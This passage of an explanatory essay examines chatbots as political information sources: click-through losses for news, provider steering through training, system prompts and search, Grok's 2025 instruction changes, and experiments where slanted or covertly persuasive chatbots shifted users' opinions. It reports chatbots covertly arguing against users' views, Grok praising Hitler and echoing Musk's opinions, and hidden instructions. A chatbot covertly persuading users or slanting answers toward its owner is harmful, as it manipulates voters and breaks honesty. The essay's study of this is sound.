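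In the *Digital News Report*, an average of 42% of chatbot users said they always or often click through to the original news, and Press Gazette gives a range from 56% in South Korea to 26% in Denmark. These are self-reports, whereas the records of actual behaviour described earlier showed that ChatGPT's users opened about 12% of its references. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that only 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. This gap mostly reflects how few people use chatbots for news (9% in those countries), so it doesn't show that chatbot users are less likely to click through.

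Suppose half of a newspaper's readers switched to a chatbot. The paper would lose 29% of its visits if they clicked through to it 42% of the time, and 44% if they clicked through 12% of the time. If a tenth of its readers switched, which reflects today's levels of use, it would lose 6% to 9%. These figures leave out AI summaries in search engines, which reach people who have never used a chatbot.

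The Reuters Institute found that people who do click through were more likely than users of search or social media to be verifying the news or finding out about the source, and less likely to want more detail. This checking seems useful, but a newspaper can't survive on readers who visit only when they doubt a story.

The damage would probably appear first in local news. Tech Times UK reports that some voters use chatbots because local media barely cover the minor races on their ballots. A chatbot can summarise what a candidate for county treasurer has published about herself, but if no reporter has looked into her record, it has no other information about her. In Condorcet's terms, voters would then share a source with less information each year.

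### Shared scrutiny or a common reference?

Critics worry that chatbots weaken the scrutiny that public information usually gets. When a newspaper prints a false claim, thousands of people read the same sentence, and a rival paper, an expert or the person it concerns can challenge it in public. A chatbot's mistake appears in a private conversation, often in slightly different words each time, and the user may be the only person who sees it. In Haner's figures, 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots said they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes, but a user who notices an error doesn't correct it for anyone else.

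The opposing argument is that many people already lacked a good common source of facts before chatbots. In the British election survey, 36% followed politics on social media, where people on opposite sides may rarely see the same facts. If both sides ask a chatbot whether crime has risen and get the same accurate figure, they can at least argue about what to do. Concentrated sources of information are also not new. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* quotes Burn-Murdoch pointing out that radio and television gave a near-monopoly to the views of elites and experts.

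Chatbots can serve as a common reference only if they give different people the same facts. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* warns that if everyone's chatbot adapts to their beliefs, people could lose the shared knowledge that public debate requires. The opposite worry is that everyone will hear the same thing, and on any one question, more of one danger means less of the other. A chatbot that told each of the 101 voters that they were right would not change the majority's accuracy, but it would make the voters who were wrong harder to convince. Adapting the explanation to the user while keeping the facts the same would avoid much of this problem.

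A shared mistake can also be easier to correct than thousands of separate ones. Once somebody notices that a chatbot gives an outdated voting deadline, its provider can fix the answer for every future user, whereas a newspaper's correction reaches few of the people who read the original story. But noticing such mistakes mostly depends on independent audits like those described earlier.

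## Who gains influence when the public trusts a chatbot?

People who trust a chatbot give some influence to the company that runs it, even if they don't trust that company. In Global Dialogues, 55% of participants trusted chatbots, but about 34% trusted AI companies. The Collective Intelligence Project describes this as trust "in the product, not the producer". Participants also rated AI companies below traditional corporations.

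American surveys show a similar but smaller gap. In Laughlin's figures for spring 2026, the share of Americans who trusted ChatGPT was 18 points higher than the share who distrusted it. For OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the difference was 9 points (32% to 23%). But 44% had no opinion of OpenAI, so its lower score may partly reflect unfamiliarity. Opinions of AI companies' leaders were worse, with 12% agreeing that they are generally credible and trustworthy and 28% agreeing that they are not trustworthy. Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten American adults were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

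The gap matters because a provider can change a chatbot's answers overnight while keeping its name, and people who learned to trust it with recipes and spreadsheets may go on trusting it about an election. A newspaper owner who wants different coverage has to pressure or replace reporters, who may resign or complain in public.

In Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, participants' trust in an unfamiliar chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during four weeks of ordinary use. The researchers then instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on basic income. Those users continued to trust it about as much as the other participants did.

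### Five ways to steer a chatbot

A provider first chooses the text that a model learns from. A model trained on little text from one side of a debate will probably present that side's arguments less well. Outsiders can rarely inspect the choice of text, and it can produce an unintended slant. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite several studies in which language models leaned left on American political issues. Elon Musk blames this lean on "woke" training data.

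The provider trains the model to give answers that raters prefer. Whoever writes the raters' guidelines can decide, for example, whether a good answer about gun control sets out both sides or recommends a policy.

The quickest way to change a chatbot's answers is to change its standing instructions, often called a system prompt. The provider adds this text before each conversation, usually where the user can't see it. Changing it requires no new training and affects every user at once.

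When a chatbot searches the web, its answers also depend on which sources it finds. Convovo, a research and design studio led by a Cornell University professor, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access. Its recommendations therefore seem to depend heavily on what it finds.

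These percentages don't show what ordinary users see, because the researchers used developer interfaces and forbade the models to give a balanced answer. OpenAI said the test does not reflect ChatGPT. The percentages also can't show whether either company intended these results. But they suggest that people outside these companies can gain influence by publishing pages that chatbots are likely to find. Velez and colleagues note growing concern about political campaigns doing this.

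Advertising gives a provider a commercial reason to steer answers. Readers can discount a labelled advertisement beside an answer, but not a hidden arrangement like the one in the first section's hotel example. A provider might also soften answers that would upset a large advertiser, as a newspaper might soften its coverage.

### How Grok's instructions changed in 2025

Grok is the best-documented case of a provider changing a chatbot's political answers. Its maker, then called xAI, changed Grok's instructions several times in 2025.

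| Date | Instructions | Reported answers |
|---|---|---|
| May | An employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa | Grok raised the subject in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments |
| July 6 | xAI told Grok to be "politically incorrect" | Grok associated the left with more political violence since 2016, a question the mid-May version had declined to answer |
| July 7–8 | An update brought back old instructions for 16 hours | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" |
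| July 11 | xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media | Answers to more than half of 41 political questions had moved to the right |

The *New York Times* tested the effect of these changes by putting the same 41 questions to Grok using the instructions from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that a version of Grok for businesses, which runs without the public chatbot's instructions, gave much more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant.

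Some changes to Grok followed complaints from Musk. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

Instructions are a crude way to steer a model, however. By July 11, about a third of Grok's answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI also apologised for Grok's answers about Hitler. The Decoder links those answers to the instruction to be politically incorrect, while xAI blamed an update that accidentally restored outdated instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for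 the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

A chatbot can also favour its owner without being told to. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI then added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis". These cases concern Grok's answers and don't show how much its users' opinions changed.

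### How governments shape chatbots

Governments can influence chatbots through the companies they regulate or buy from. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek, a leading Chinese chatbot, refuses to discuss some subjects, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Users can see a refusal, but they would have more trouble noticing that an answer about economic policy had left out the main criticisms.

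Trust in the Chinese state seems to carry over to DeepSeek. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people online in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Respondents rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT for competence and for emotional trust, such as feeling understood and being willing to share personal matters. The table compares people with low and high trust in the government's handling of AI (one standard deviation below and above the average).

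| Rating from 1 to 5 | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, low trust in government | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Competence, high trust in government | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Emotional trust, low trust in government | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Emotional trust, high trust in government | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

People who trusted the government more rated both chatbots higher, so some of them may be trusting in general. But DeepSeek's lead also grew with trust in government, especially for emotional trust, and a general tendency to trust would not obviously explain that. Huang and colleagues suggest that people who trust the state see a domestic model's content filters as protection rather than a defect. The survey didn't ask about the filters, so it didn't test this explanation. Most respondents were young students, and some respondents may have hesitated to criticise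 the government.

Higher trust in a domestic model doesn't necessarily make it more persuasive. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found in an experiment with 403 people that a model's perceived national origin did not affect its persuasiveness. A government could still benefit if trust leads people to choose the domestic chatbot and use it more often.

The US government has used its power as a customer to influence AI companies. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December, Reuters reported that the government would require AI vendors to measure political bias in the models they sell to it. The order doesn't cover chatbots for the public, and companies can refuse the business. It may still affect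 public chatbots if providers find it cheaper to train one model for everyone.

Deciding what counts as neutral is difficult. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of ideological dogma, but a later administration could choose an example from the right. A provider that wanted to keep its federal contracts would then have a reason to change its model after an election.

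### What deliberately slanted models do to opinions

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans each used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which. In one task, they asked it about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage. In the other, they played the mayor of a city, divided money among four services, and discussed their plan with the chatbot before making a final decision.

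The slanted models influenced even people from the opposing party. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share of the money by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral model also moved both parties to the left. A provider can therefore influence opinion with a model it considers neutral.

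Only 54% of the people who used a slanted model said it was likely or definitely biased. Those who noticed were influenced about as much as those who didn't, although the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a difference. The slanted models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things, so a fact-checker might find nothing wrong with either. For example, the conservative model talked more about safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal model talked more about equity.

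People can also adopt an AI's slant when it helps them write. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which more than 1,500 participants wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to take that side as those who had no assistant.

Later experiments with 2,582 people tested slanted autocomplete suggestions on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that opinions on testing shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. Most people who saw slanted suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

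Warning people about the slant, either before or after they wrote, made no difference. But warnings did reduce persuasion in experiments on political conversations, one set by Orchinik and Rand and another by DiGiuseppe and Robison. One possible reason is that people can argue with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them, while an autocomplete suggestion appears as they are forming their own sentence.

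Most of these studies measured opinions immediately. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues also measured them three weeks later. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable to it or balanced. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations at first, and the effect was still 0.10 after three weeks. Unlike participants in the covert experiment, however, these people had to discuss the subject.

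### From opinions to votes

A small effect can still involve many people if they all use the same chatbot. Suppose that 30% of an electorate of 100 million use one system, and that it moves opinion on an issue by 1 percentage point among them:

100,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 300,000 changed opinions

The 30% figure is plausible because it lies between the shares of American adults who use ChatGPT (44%) and Gemini (about a quarter). The 1-point effect matches the estimate for eight weeks of covert persuasion, though that estimate could be due to chance. An ordinary chatbot might have less effect, but one that argued openly could have far more.

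Not every changed opinion changes a vote, because some people don't vote and others care more about something else. If 60% of the 300,000 vote, and a tenth of those switch parties because of this issue, 18,000 votes change. Each switch changes the gap between the two parties by two votes, so the gap would change by 36,000 votes, or 0.06% of the 60 million cast. That would rarely decide a national election. If the chatbot instead moved people's choice of party by 1 percentage point, 180,000 votes would change and the gap would change by 0.6% of votes cast, enough to decide a very close election.

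One-sided media may have changed more votes than this. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the introduction of Fox News in 1996 led 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. But news channel viewers hear about politics regularly, while chatbot users seldom ask about it. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic which found that users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

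The effects of rival chatbots may also largely cancel out. If 25% of the electorate used a second system that moved opinion by 1 point in the opposite direction, it would change 250,000 opinions, leaving a net change of 50,000. The totals would barely change, but up to 550,000 people would have changed their minds, and the users of the two chatbots would disagree more.

If both providers pushed in the same direction, their effects would add up. Velez and colleagues argue that AI companies are more likely to steer users towards policies the companies favour than to steer them on issues such as abortion, where the companies have no evident stake. Competitors could disagree about parties and still share an interest in lighter AI regulation. Their models might also agree on some subjects by accident, since *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model's position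 on a topic can differ from its average political leaning. Chatbots may therefore have less combined influence on votes for candidates, where Grok and GPT pulled in opposite directions, than on less prominent policy questions.

### What limits a provider's influence

When chatbots compete, users who dislike one's slant can switch to another. In the experiment on covert persuasion, people whose chatbot argued against their views rated it as slightly more biased than other participants did and said they were slightly less willing to keep using it. The differences were about 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and these people didn't send detectably fewer messages. Participants were paid to use the chatbot, so it isn't clear how many would have stopped using it otherwise.

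Competition also won't produce neutral chatbots if people prefer one that shares their politics. And someone who switches to another company's chatbot may end up with the same model. In October 2026, for example, Musk said that his company's Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*).

The risk of exposure is a stronger limit, because a provider can't steer users without changing what the chatbot tells them. Independent auditors can ask the same questions every week and check whether the answers shift. After the "white genocide" episode, xAI published Grok's system prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). But a published prompt doesn't reveal how the company trained the model, and it may not be complete. Begeek reports that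 Convovo's researchers found additional hidden instructions in some of their requests to Grok. Auditors would also have trouble detecting a slant that appeared only for certain users, such as undecided voters in one state.

Accusations of bias can do harm too. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, warnings about ChatGPT's politics made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. A politician who dislikes a chatbot's accurate answers about the economy could get a similar effect by calling the chatbot biased, without having any control over it.

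Open models, which anyone can download, also weaken a provider's control. Another company can run DeepSeek's published models without the filters in DeepSeek's own app, and researchers can test them without asking permission. But a downloaded copy keeps any slant from training until somebody retrains it, and whoever runs the copy can add their own. Most people use a company's app rather than running a model themselves, so open models mainly benefit them by helping smaller companies compete.

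Some providers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which both include a commitment to honesty. The public can compare a chatbot's answers with these documents, and a company that breaks its own rules risks embarrassment. But the company writes the rules, decides what they mean and can change them. In 2025, Musk's company described Grok as committed to "political neutrality" while changing its instructions in ways that moved its answers to the right.

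Governments could enforce such rules, but many Americans don't trust theirs to do it. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Laughlin found that the share of Americans who distrust the federal government to use AI responsibly was 28 points larger than the share who trust it, twice the gap for AI companies. A government that decides what counts as a neutral answer could use that power to favour itself. A law could avoid some of this danger by requiring providers to disclose their chatbots' instructions and give auditors access, without regulating the content of political answers.
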